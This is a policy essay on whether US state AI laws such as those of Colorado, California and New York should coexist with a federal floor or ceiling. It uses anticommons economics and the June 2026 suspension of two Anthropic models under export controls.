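Some state AI laws offer useful comparisons. Utah allows therapy chatbots and Illinois does not, so researchers could study how people who need help fare in each state. Since October 2026, Connecticut employers who give the official notice of large layoffs must also disclose whether AI played a part, Mills reports. Other states can copy the requirement if it produces good information about AI and jobs, and if employers give useless answers, the wasted effort is limited to Connecticut.

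Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has banned AI tools that turn a picture of a person into a realistic nude, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued a few days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violates free speech, but a federal court refused to suspend it. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case, the judge relied mainly on the company's delay of almost three months and its failure to show irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The decision leaves the free-speech question open but lets other states see how the ban works in the meantime.

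Thierer objects that a national company will follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, ending the experiment with different state laws. This is a good objection for rules about training, but a much weaker one for rules about layoff notices or chatbots, which can differ from state to state. Even for those rules, a state learns little unless its law takes effect and someone measures the results, which never happened with the best-known state AI law.

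### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024, Colorado passed SB 24-205, often called the country's first comprehensive AI law. It applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those used in important decisions about people's lives. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, lists jobs, health care, education and housing among the areas it covered. The law could have applied both to a landlord who used software to choose between tenants and to the company that made the software.

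The act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI output that unlawfully disadvantages people of a particular race, sex or other protected group. It also called for risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments of each system. People had a right to notice, to correct mistakes and to appeal. The state's attorney general would enforce the act, and individuals could not sue under it.

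Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, a Democrat, was among the first to object. He signed the bill with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026, according to *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) in Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog for the finance industry. Technology companies also criticised it. The blog says many people feared that private lawyers would find ways to exploit the law's ambiguities even without a right to sue.

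Legislators agreed that the act needed changes but not on which ones. They passed no revision in their regular 2025 session. Several competing bills then failed in a special session that August, and at the last minute the legislature settled for delaying the start date to 30 June 2026. In October, Polis set up a working group, which published a proposal in mid-March 2026, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

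xAI sued in April, and the Justice Department joined its case. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement, by the account of the business website Enterprise DNA. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, also said he would not enforce the act that summer, Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes. The legislature then passed the working group's proposal almost word for word as SB 26-189, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The old act was gone before it had taken effect and before any court had decided whether it was constitutional.

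Colorado's new AI law drops the duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments. It retains requirements to inform people and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. These requirements apply when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about someone. A landlord's software company would no longer have to show that it took care to prevent discrimination, but applicants would still have rights to information about how the software was used.

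In July 2026, a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination even though the state had already repealed it, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Weiser's office held a hearing in October on detailed rules for the new law. Technology, banking and other business groups complained that the draft rules could conflict with existing laws and left too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the law's start in January.

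### Self-correction or an expensive mistake

On a favorable reading, Colorado passed an ambitious law, listened to the objections and fixed it before it could do much damage. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) takes this view and says the new law focuses more on the results of AI decisions than on the technology. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the rewrite had broad bipartisan support. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez was a sponsor of both the 2024 act and the rewrite. Other states could see Colorado's trouble and avoid it, which may help explain why broad bills on algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared in 2026.

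A central regulator can make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions that European Union institutions agreed in May 2026 to delay parts of the EU's AI Act. Because that single Act covers all 27 member countries, the delay affected companies in all of them.

On a harsher reading, Colorado gave in to industry and the federal government more than it corrected itself. After two years of uncertainty, any company that had prepared early for the 2024 act had spent money on assessments that Colorado no longer requires. Companies outside the state had to prepare too if they had customers there. Residents waited two years for protection from discrimination and then lost the main part of it. EPIC describes the new law as a repeal of "significant portions" of the old one and a further delay.

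The order of events somewhat supports the more charitable reading. Polis asked for changes on the day he signed the act, and the working group published its proposal before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain the new law's content, though it may have helped the bill pass. Federal pressure is harder to rule out, because the White House had been campaigning against state AI laws since 2025, and Goodwin lists that campaign among the reasons for the rewrite.

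Colorado's act, though, produced very little as an experiment. It showed other legislatures how much opposition a broad duty of care would meet. But no company ever had to comply with the duty, so by Landau's definition the experiment never began, and nobody found out whether the duty would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost.

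## The case for a federal floor and shared procedures

Some lawmakers want to keep several regulators but cut the duplicated work. Congress would set minimum duties for frontier developers, states could require more, and regulators would accept each other's paperwork where their requirements overlapped. This compromise would give the federal government the safety work that depends on classified knowledge and keep Landau's second regulator, who may catch what the first one missed. Ideally, a company would pay for a second review only if it examined something the first had not.

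### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill that Obernolte introduced in July with five cosponsors, including Trahan. A month earlier the two had published the draft Great American AI Act, with its three-year ban on state laws. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock thought that draft was the best federal plan so far for frontier safety, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The FRONTIER Act limits its preemption to three subjects.

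The bill covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion). Any later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said this would reach only a "handful of companies" and spare start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The duties grow with the developer's size, measured by its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years:

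- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases the model, and must report serious safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, register with the Under Secretary and hire an independent auditor every year.
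- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a federally licensed verification organisation, which reports to the government at least every six months.

The auditor checks whether the company followed its own plan, while the verification organisation judges whether the plan is good enough. A company whose plan called for only one weak test could pass the audit by running that test but still fail verification. To pass both, it would have to show that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

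If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after finding danger again. No other federal official, not even the President, could restrict a frontier model on that ground. This clause addresses the anticommons worry by giving one federal official a power that several might otherwise claim. Agencies could still refuse approval on other grounds, so the FDA could reject the San Francisco company's scan reader because it missed tumours.

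The July text also let states help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the incident reports companies send to the Under Secretary, and could sue a company for breaking the rules. If the federal Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. A developer would therefore file one report under one set of rules, but officials in many states could read and act on it.

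### From a ceiling to a floor

Section 9(b) of the July text barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. The July bill therefore set a ceiling on state law, but only in areas where it also set a federal rule. Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025) had similarly recommended that Congress displace state laws only on subjects that its own rules cover.

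The bill's preemption covers more models than its duties do. The duties apply only above 10^26 operations, but section 9 defines an AI developer as anyone who builds or trains an AI model of any size. For example, the July text appears to bar Illinois from requiring companies to report the theft of a smaller model, because its preemption covers security incidents involving any AI model. The federal rules would not require a report either.

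If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, a dangerous model could fall below the bill's threshold. The Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it, because the bill only allows raising it. Under a federal ceiling, the states could not step in while Congress decided what to do.

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that turns section 9(b) into "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State laws would survive if they protect people more than the federal law does. For example, Illinois could keep its yearly audit if it were stricter than the federal one, and a state could probably regulate smaller models too.

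It may be hard to tell which of two laws protects people more. Suppose a state made developers publish details of their safeguards that the federal law allowed them to redact. The public would learn more about the model, but so would anyone planning to attack it. Someone would have to decide whether the state law was stricter or merely different. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so it was unclear who would decide or by what test.

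The floor also lacks the support that the ceiling had. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a newsletter article of 4 December, that Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan is still talking to him. H.R. 9925 as Obernolte introduced it still contains the ceiling.

### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's revision. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The sponsors released a discussion draft of the full text on 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News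 Service.

The draft is much stricter than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even within the company. The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how quickly a developer's models gained new capabilities. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months. A separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get a federal licence before releasing an advanced model. None of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

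If the federal government had to approve each model and a floor let states require their own approvals, a developer might need several permissions for one release, much like Heller's Moscow trader. If the law required only disclosure, extra state reports would take time but wouldn't stop a release. People who support both a floor and federal licensing therefore have good reason to give only one regulator the power to refuse a release, even if states can add other duties.

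### Coordination without preemption

Regulators can also reduce duplication without displacing any state law. California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal rule, and while it does, it also complies with California's reporting rule. If it breaks the federal rule, it breaks California law as well, so the state can still punish it. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

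The clause covers incident reports but not safety plans. Congress has passed no incident-reporting law for frontier models, so California has had none to designate. But California can also designate federal guidance, so an agency could publish a suitable reporting standard without waiting for Congress.

The clause would be much more useful if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with a floor. The July bill's list of reportable incidents closely resembles the one in California's SB 53, and its deadline is shorter. California could therefore probably accept a federal report in place of its own. The state might then lose direct access to the reports, since SB 53 does not require the federal rule to send them to California, but the bill's opt-in for attorneys general would restore that access.

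Law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi examined similar problems among federal agencies in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, a 2012 *Harvard Law Review* article. They recommend better coordination rather than mergers, which they argue will not solve the problems of overlapping powers. Agencies can consult each other, sign agreements about who does what, or write rules jointly. In joint rulemaking, agencies with separate legal powers share their analysis and issue matching requirements.

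In 2010, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency regulated cars' greenhouse gas emissions and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulated their fuel economy. A car that burns less fuel also emits less carbon dioxide, so rules written separately could have placed conflicting demands on the design of the same engine. The agencies wrote their standards together so that a carmaker could build one fleet to satisfy both. California, which had its own greenhouse gas standards, agreed to treat cars that met the federal ones as meeting California's too.

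That arrangement lasted while the governments agreed on how strict to be. In 2018, when federal officials planned to weaken their standards, California changed its rule to accept only the earlier, stricter version. Under SB 53, a weaker federal reporting rule would similarly lose its designation. This protects Californians, but companies could not count on the single standard lasting.

Coordination takes time for meetings and joint drafts, and the strictest kind that Freeman and Rossi describe lets one agency veto another's actions. Regulators who agree on everything may also start to share blind spots, which would undo the benefit Landau saw in having several of them. This risk is smaller when regulators share a form than when they share a judgement about whether a model is safe.

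States could also recognise each other's work. Under a compact of about forty states, nurses licensed in their home state can work in the others but must follow local rules on patient care. Similarly, New York and Illinois could accept an AI safety plan that a developer had already filed in California, and Illinois could still require its audit. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so their requirements overlap considerably. Companies could respond by filing in whichever state checked least. A federal floor would reduce this risk, because a plan filed in any state would have to meet the national minimum.

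A common form is the most modest of these tools. State insurance regulators already collect insurers' annual accounts on a standard form, which their national association maintains. An AI incident form could begin with the questions every regulator asks and end with a page for each state's additional questions. Companies would spend less time writing reports, but they would need just as much legal advice. If New York and California defined an incident differently, a company would have to decide separately whether each state's law required a report.

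### Would a floor leave the patchwork in place?

Companies want federal preemption mainly to escape differing state rules, but a federal floor would let states keep the strictest ones. Broadband Breakfast asks whether a floor would leave the industry with the same patchwork it has now. CCIA, a tech trade group, has been fighting state AI laws one state at a time. In May it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, saying the bill could create "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

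A floor alone could increase the overlap. If all three state frontier laws were strict enough to survive, a developer would answer to four laws instead of three. Suppose each required a safety plan and an incident report, and both the federal law and Illinois required an audit. One incident and one year's audits would then leave the developer with ten tasks: four plans, four reports and two audits. If every regulator accepted the same plan, report and audit, there would be three tasks, plus anything extra a state required. The floor's supporters therefore need the shared procedures as much as the floor. Congress could write these procedures into the law by letting states ask for more but making them accept the federal filing where the requirements overlap.

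Paperwork is easier to fix than Frazier's main concern, a state law that changes how developers train their models. A common form would not help with that. None of the three frontier laws changes training yet, so a federal floor would do little harm for now. Congress could also combine a floor for disclosure and audits with a ceiling on rules about training, which would address Frazier's concern and leave the existing state laws mostly intact.

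Whether the rules stayed uniform would also depend on whether the federal floor kept up with the technology. Congress has not raised the federal minimum wage since 2009, for example, and about thirty states now set a higher one. AI rules could become outdated faster. The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring the Under Secretary to review the minimum contents of safety plans every year, but a computing threshold that can only rise would not help the floor keep up.

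### Would a federal law lead to a ceiling?

Some people who want strict rules fear that a federal law would eventually become a ceiling, whatever its sponsors intended. Trahan's revision shows that small changes in wording can separate a floor from a ceiling, and another lawmaker could reverse those changes just as easily. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. The Senate could therefore replace the floor in a House bill with a ceiling.

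The November elections only partly change this. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) think the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork. A bill will still need some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and it will need the signature of a president whose administration wants to stop states from regulating AI development. Preemption is an obvious thing for Republicans to ask for in return for their votes.

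A weak federal law could also reduce the political will to pass a strong one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, warns that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could have this effect just when Congress seems open to tougher rules. He considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The fear that a federal AI law would lead Congress to displace state laws has some historical support. Bullock finds that when Congress displaced state laws on earlier technologies, it had first decided how it wanted to regulate them. By passing a federal AI law, Congress would have made that decision for AI. But the takeovers he describes were partial. Cities were the first to regulate electricity, for example, and states began to take over in 1907. When Congress intervened in 1935, it took charge of interstate transmission and wholesale sales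 but left retail sales to the states.

Opposing every federal bill would not prevent a ceiling, as the attempted moratorium of 2025 showed. If a later Congress added a ceiling to the FRONTIER Act, developers would still face audits, incident reports and emergency orders, whereas a moratorium on its own would leave frontier developers with almost no specific duties. Fear of a ceiling is a good reason to reject a weak bill or a bad deal on preemption, but a much weaker reason to reject a strong floor.

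## Whether AI rules work as separate vetoes

A national rulebook, a federal floor and a shared incident form would all reduce the number of separate demands on an AI company. How much that would help depends on how the demands combine. Each extra regulator makes things worse if every regulator can block a product or charge for approving it. But if they all require roughly the same document, a tenth regulator adds very little to the work of satisfying the first nine. Economists have modelled the first situation closely, but most AI rules lack the features those models depend on.

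### Two permits for one parking space

Heller remarked in his 1998 article that nobody had built a formal economic model of the anticommons. Buchanan and Yoon supplied one in *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000). They imagine a vacant lot beside a village, with plenty of free parking a mile away. Every driver values a space in the lot, but less as it fills up. If parking there is free, cars keep arriving until the lot is so crowded that drivers might as well park a mile away.

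Q is the number of cars and P is the value of a space to each driver. The model assumes that P = a − bQ, where a is the value of a space in an empty lot and b is the amount by which each extra car lowers that value. With a = 100 and b = 1, a space is worth $50 when there are 50 cars and nothing when there are 100. An owner who charges for entry earns P × Q, which peaks at $2,500 when the price is $50 and 50 cars park. Fifty cars is also the best use of the lot. With fewer cars, good spaces stand empty, and with more, each newcomer's crowding harms the other drivers by more than the newcomer gains.

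Now suppose the lot has two owners who don't cooperate. One sells green permits, the other sells red permits, and a driver needs both. If each charges $25, the total is still $50 and each owner earns $1,250. If the green owner then raises the price to $26, one driver leaves. The green owner earns 26 × 49 = $1,274, a gain of $24, while the red owner earns 25 × 49 = $1,225, a loss of $25. Their joint income falls by $1, but each owner has the same reason to raise their own price.

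They stop when neither can gain by changing price. If the prices are P₁ and P₂, there are (a − P₁ − P₂)/b cars, and the green owner earns P₁(a − P₁ − P₂)/b. That is highest when a − 2P₁ − P₂ = 0, so the green owner's best price is (a − P₂)/2. The red owner's is (a − P₁)/2 by the same reasoning, and both conditions hold only if each charges a/3. With n owners who each charge p, the condition becomes a − 2p − (n − 1)p = 0, so p = a/(n + 1). The lot then holds (a/b)/(n + 1) cars, and the owners' joint income is n(a²/b)/(n + 1)². These are the results for a = 100 and b = 1:

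| Owners | Price of each permit | Total price | Cars | Joint income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $50.00 | 50 | $2,500 |
| 2 | $33.33 | $66.67 | 33.3 | $2,222 |
| 5 | $16.67 | $83.33 | 16.7 | $1,389 |
| 50 | $1.96 | $98.04 | 2.0 | $192 |

The last row is worrying for a country with fifty states. Each of the fifty owners charges less than $2, which they could reasonably call trivial, but the combined price keeps almost everyone out. The owners also do badly, sharing $192 when a single owner would earn $2,500. They would all gain by selling one $50 ticket and splitting the money, but Buchanan and Yoon assume that something prevents such a deal.

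Buchanan came across a real case in Sardinia in 1999. An entrepreneur who wanted to build a seaside resort with a hunting reserve needed permits from several regional agencies, including the tourist board and the wildlife protection agency, any of which could stop the project. Buchanan and Yoon concede that, unlike the parking owners, officials may not be trying to maximise income, and that the law may let them refuse a permit only for good cause. They also point out that an official who opposes a project on principle may not respond to offers of compensation, which makes a deal harder.

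### Everyone's permission or anyone's ban

Regulators can also share power in ways that the parking lot example does not cover. *Two Dimensions of Regulatory Competition*, by Parisi, Schulz and Klick, distinguishes regulators who permit something that is illegal by default from regulators who restrict something that is legal by default. It also considers whether all the regulators have to act or one is enough. In its example, two imaginary agencies license barbers, and a barber might need a licence from both or from just one of them.

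Their main result compares regulators who act separately with what the same regulators would choose if they acted together:

| | All must act | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Permitting | Too little permitted | Too much permitted |
| Restricting | Too little restricted | Too much restricted |

The parking lot belongs at the top left because drivers need both permits. If either permit were enough, the two owners would undercut each other and let in too many cars. The pattern is reversed for restrictions. If both agencies had to agree before banning a barber, some bad barbers would keep working because one agency did nothing. If either agency could ban a barber alone, some barbers would lose their jobs even though the two agencies together would have let them keep working.

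The paper uses the letter x with opposite meanings in its proofs and in the original table. The proofs make sense only if x measures how much a regulator holds back. For a parking permit, that is the price, which ends up too high when drivers need both permits. In the table, X is how much the regulators do, so the same outcome appears as too few permits. In the table's row on restrictions, X is the amount of restriction, so x in the proofs has to mean leniency. With those meanings, the proofs and the table agree.

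"Too much" and "too little" are relative to the regulators' own joint goals, not the public's. The goal might be to collect fees or to pursue a mission such as preventing discrimination. If it is a mission, the result holds only if the regulators' missions differ at least partly.

State AI laws mostly belong at the bottom right of the table, because AI products are legal by default and any state can restrict them. A state's restrictions on how developers train their models affect the whole country, so the theory predicts more restriction than the states would choose together. Frazier makes a similar complaint about California.

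Yet Buzbee predicted that a similar arrangement would lead to neglect. Parisi and colleagues assume that each regulator gains something by acting, whereas the Ohio legislator in Buzbee's example gains very little. Over-restriction is therefore more likely on subjects such as companion chatbots, where legislators can win credit from local voters, than on catastrophic risk.

If regulators tend to abuse their powers, Parisi and colleagues prefer that a ban take effect only when several regulators agree. That would protect companies from a single overzealous state, but a danger that only one regulator noticed would go unregulated, and the benefit Landau saw in duplication would be lost. If regulators are well informed and well meaning, Parisi and colleagues favour a single regulator or close coordination.

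The paper's evidence is thin. Its main example is that China's economy grew much faster than Russia's in the 1990s, which the paper links to Beijing's greater control over local officials. But the two countries differed in many other ways.

### The strictest rule or the sum of the rules

In the parking lot, paying for a green permit doesn't reduce the price of the red one, so the costs add up. Under most regulation, though, one action can satisfy several rules. A car with brakes good enough for the strictest state is legal in the others too, so its maker pays for only one set of brakes.

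Suppose 100 customers would use an AI product if it were free, and each dollar of extra cost per customer drives one away. Five states have rules that would cost $4, $6, $8, $10 and $12 per customer. If the company has to meet each rule separately, the total cost is $40 per customer and 60 customers remain. If meeting the $12 rule also satisfies the other four, the cost is $12 and 88 remain.

The gap widens as more states add rules. Suppose each state's rule costs a random amount between $0 and $12. Five such rules would add up to about $30 on average, and fifty to about $300, far more than anyone would pay. The strictest of five would cost about $10 on average, and the strictest of fifty just under $12. Going from five states to fifty therefore loses the company about two customers if only the strictest rule matters, but all of them if the costs add up.

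A single strict rule can do great harm. If one state's rule cost $90 per customer, only ten customers would remain, and repealing the other 49 laws would not bring back any of the lost customers. The International Center for Law & Economics objects that a national firm has to follow the strictest state. Where that is true, the problem is how strict that state is, not how many states have laws. A lighter national rule would help, but a shared form would not, and a strict national rule would be just as bad.

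Many real cases fall between the two extremes, because one state may be strictest about safety plans and another about incident reports. Suppose California's rules cost $12 for plans and $2 for reports, while New York's cost $5 for plans and $6 for reports. A company that follows the stricter state on each subject pays $12 + $6 = $18, which is more than the $14 for California alone but less than the $25 total for both states.

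The total delay also depends on whether the reviews overlap. If fifty regulators each took 30 days to review a model, they would finish in 30 days working at the same time, but in 1,500 days, or just over four years, working one after another.

Some rules conflict, so no single product can satisfy them all, as with therapy chatbots in Utah and Illinois. Even then, a state's ban blocks the product only in that state. An anticommons requires several regulators who can each block the product for the same customers.

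California's rules for driverless taxis come close to working as separate vetoes. A company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles and another from the Public Utilities Commission before it can charge passengers for rides without a driver. Either agency can block the service by refusing its permit, although neither can charge whatever it likes for one. Both agencies belong to the same state, so the problem doesn't depend on how many states have AI laws.

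### What California and New York require of developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the best test among the state laws, because they govern the same conduct of the same companies. The full texts are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, and New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and both reserve their heaviest duties for large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They share these main duties:

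- A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including tests for dangerous capabilities, outside evaluations and the security of unreleased models.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
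- A large developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company, normally every three months.
- Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, for which New York allows much less time than California.
- No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

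Neither California's law nor New York's requires a developer to get state approval before releasing a model. One framework can probably serve both states, since both laws require it to cover the same ten subjects. California requires a description of how the developer approaches each subject, and New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer handles it, so a framework written for New York should satisfy California. Both laws also let a developer include its transparency report in a larger document, such as the system card that many companies already publish with a new model. For these duties, complying with both laws is not much more work than complying with the stricter one.

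A developer that reports on internal use every three months will send eight summaries a year instead of four, though it could presumably send both states the same text. Each law also makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, so obeying one law does not excuse a company from another, though a single document could still satisfy both. But a large developer that published no framework could owe each state up to $1 million for the same omission, and New York can charge up to $3 million for later violations.

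Both states can also fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. If a company promised not to release any model that failed a certain safety test and then released one, it could owe a penalty in each state. This is the closest either law comes to forbidding a particular release, but the company wrote the rule and could avoid the risk by promising less.

New York has one provision that resembles a priced permit. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a share of the cost of administering the law. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts. But unlike the parking owners, the office in charge can't charge whatever developers are willing to pay, and the law gives it no power to reject a developer it considers unsafe.

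The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share. A full year of fines would come to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. If several states copied the provision, the fees would add up, but a company would owe them once per state rather than once per customer, so they would seldom give it a reason to turn a customer away.

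New York's AI requirements may expand. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the current law, whose text allows new reporting and publication requirements. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May, would go further by setting minimum standards for developers' frameworks. The state could then object to a company's plan for handling a risk, as well as to its description of the plan. If California adopted different standards, developers could still follow the stricter state on each point unless the two conflicted.

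California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically governs how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It also lets developers meet its incident-reporting requirement by following an equivalent federal rule. New York's amended RAISE Act does the same, but requires developers to send the state copies of the reports. Both legislatures evidently saw that duplicate requirements could accumulate.

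### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The clearest veto over AI models in 2026 came from the federal government. At the start of June, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order called this framework voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that the order cited no law allowing compulsory licensing, and expected the courts to frustrate any attempt to impose licensing without one.

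Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, the government used a different power, export controls, to bar all foreign nationals from using them, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note, advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

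The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said officials had described only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said other public models could do the same, and warned that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The administration said Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had not taken it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

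On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The remaining controls ended a few days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes closer cooperation with the government on testing before release and on sharing information. In effect, Anthropic promised this cooperation in exchange for the lifting of the controls. In his June letter, Lutnick also reserved the right to change the terms later, so the government could demand more even after Anthropic had done what it promised.

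OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. Under pressure from the administration, it first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-advisory firm RANE. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default.

Critics with different politics concluded that the voluntary framework is not really voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls it involuntary preapproval in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls it "voluntary" in name only and says that the administration reportedly completed it in early August without publishing it. The framework was still secret in October, when Conner wrote in *The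 Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

The critics are right about the practical effect. A company can legally refuse to give the government early access, but it now knows that the Commerce Department can shut off a model soon after release. The order itself created no licence, as Just Security said, but the department didn't need one because it already had export controls. Anthropic complied on the day it received the directive.

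None of this makes an anticommons, because the Commerce Department both imposed and lifted the controls. That puts Anthropic in the first row of the parking table, with one owner. Anthropic objected to an unclear process with poor evidence, not to several regulators blocking each other. It supports a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as Congress creates a fair and transparent process. The losses in the lower rows would require at least one other body with a similar power over the same release, such as a state with its own licensing law.

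### Whether the blocked activity is worth having

In Buchanan and Yoon's parking lot, parking affects only the drivers and owners, so every car that stays away is a loss once there are fewer than 50. Suppose each parked car also leaks oil and does $40 of damage to the neighbours. After subtracting the damage, the best number of cars is 30, worth $900. A single owner who ignores the neighbours still admits 50 cars, worth $500. Two owners who fail to cooperate admit about 33, worth $889. Even five such owners produce a better result than one, admitting about 17 cars worth $722.

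Suppose instead that each car brings the neighbours a $40 benefit, perhaps because the drivers are doctors visiting the village. The best number of cars rises to 70, and each extra owner reduces the value, from $4,500 with one owner to $3,556 with two and $2,056 with five. An extra veto can therefore help or hurt, depending on what it blocks.

Buchanan and Yoon accept that environmental agencies have stopped some projects that would have done more harm than good, as well as some worthwhile ones. California's driverless taxis show why a second veto can be useful. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise expand its paid driverless service in San Francisco. That October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the separate permits that Cruise also needed to run cars without drivers.

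A veto over a safety measure is much harder to defend. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release. Conner asks whether the secret American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the United States could block a British safety test without making the model safer. The order of 12 June had a similar side effect, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including any who worked on safety. Axios reports that losing the models also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

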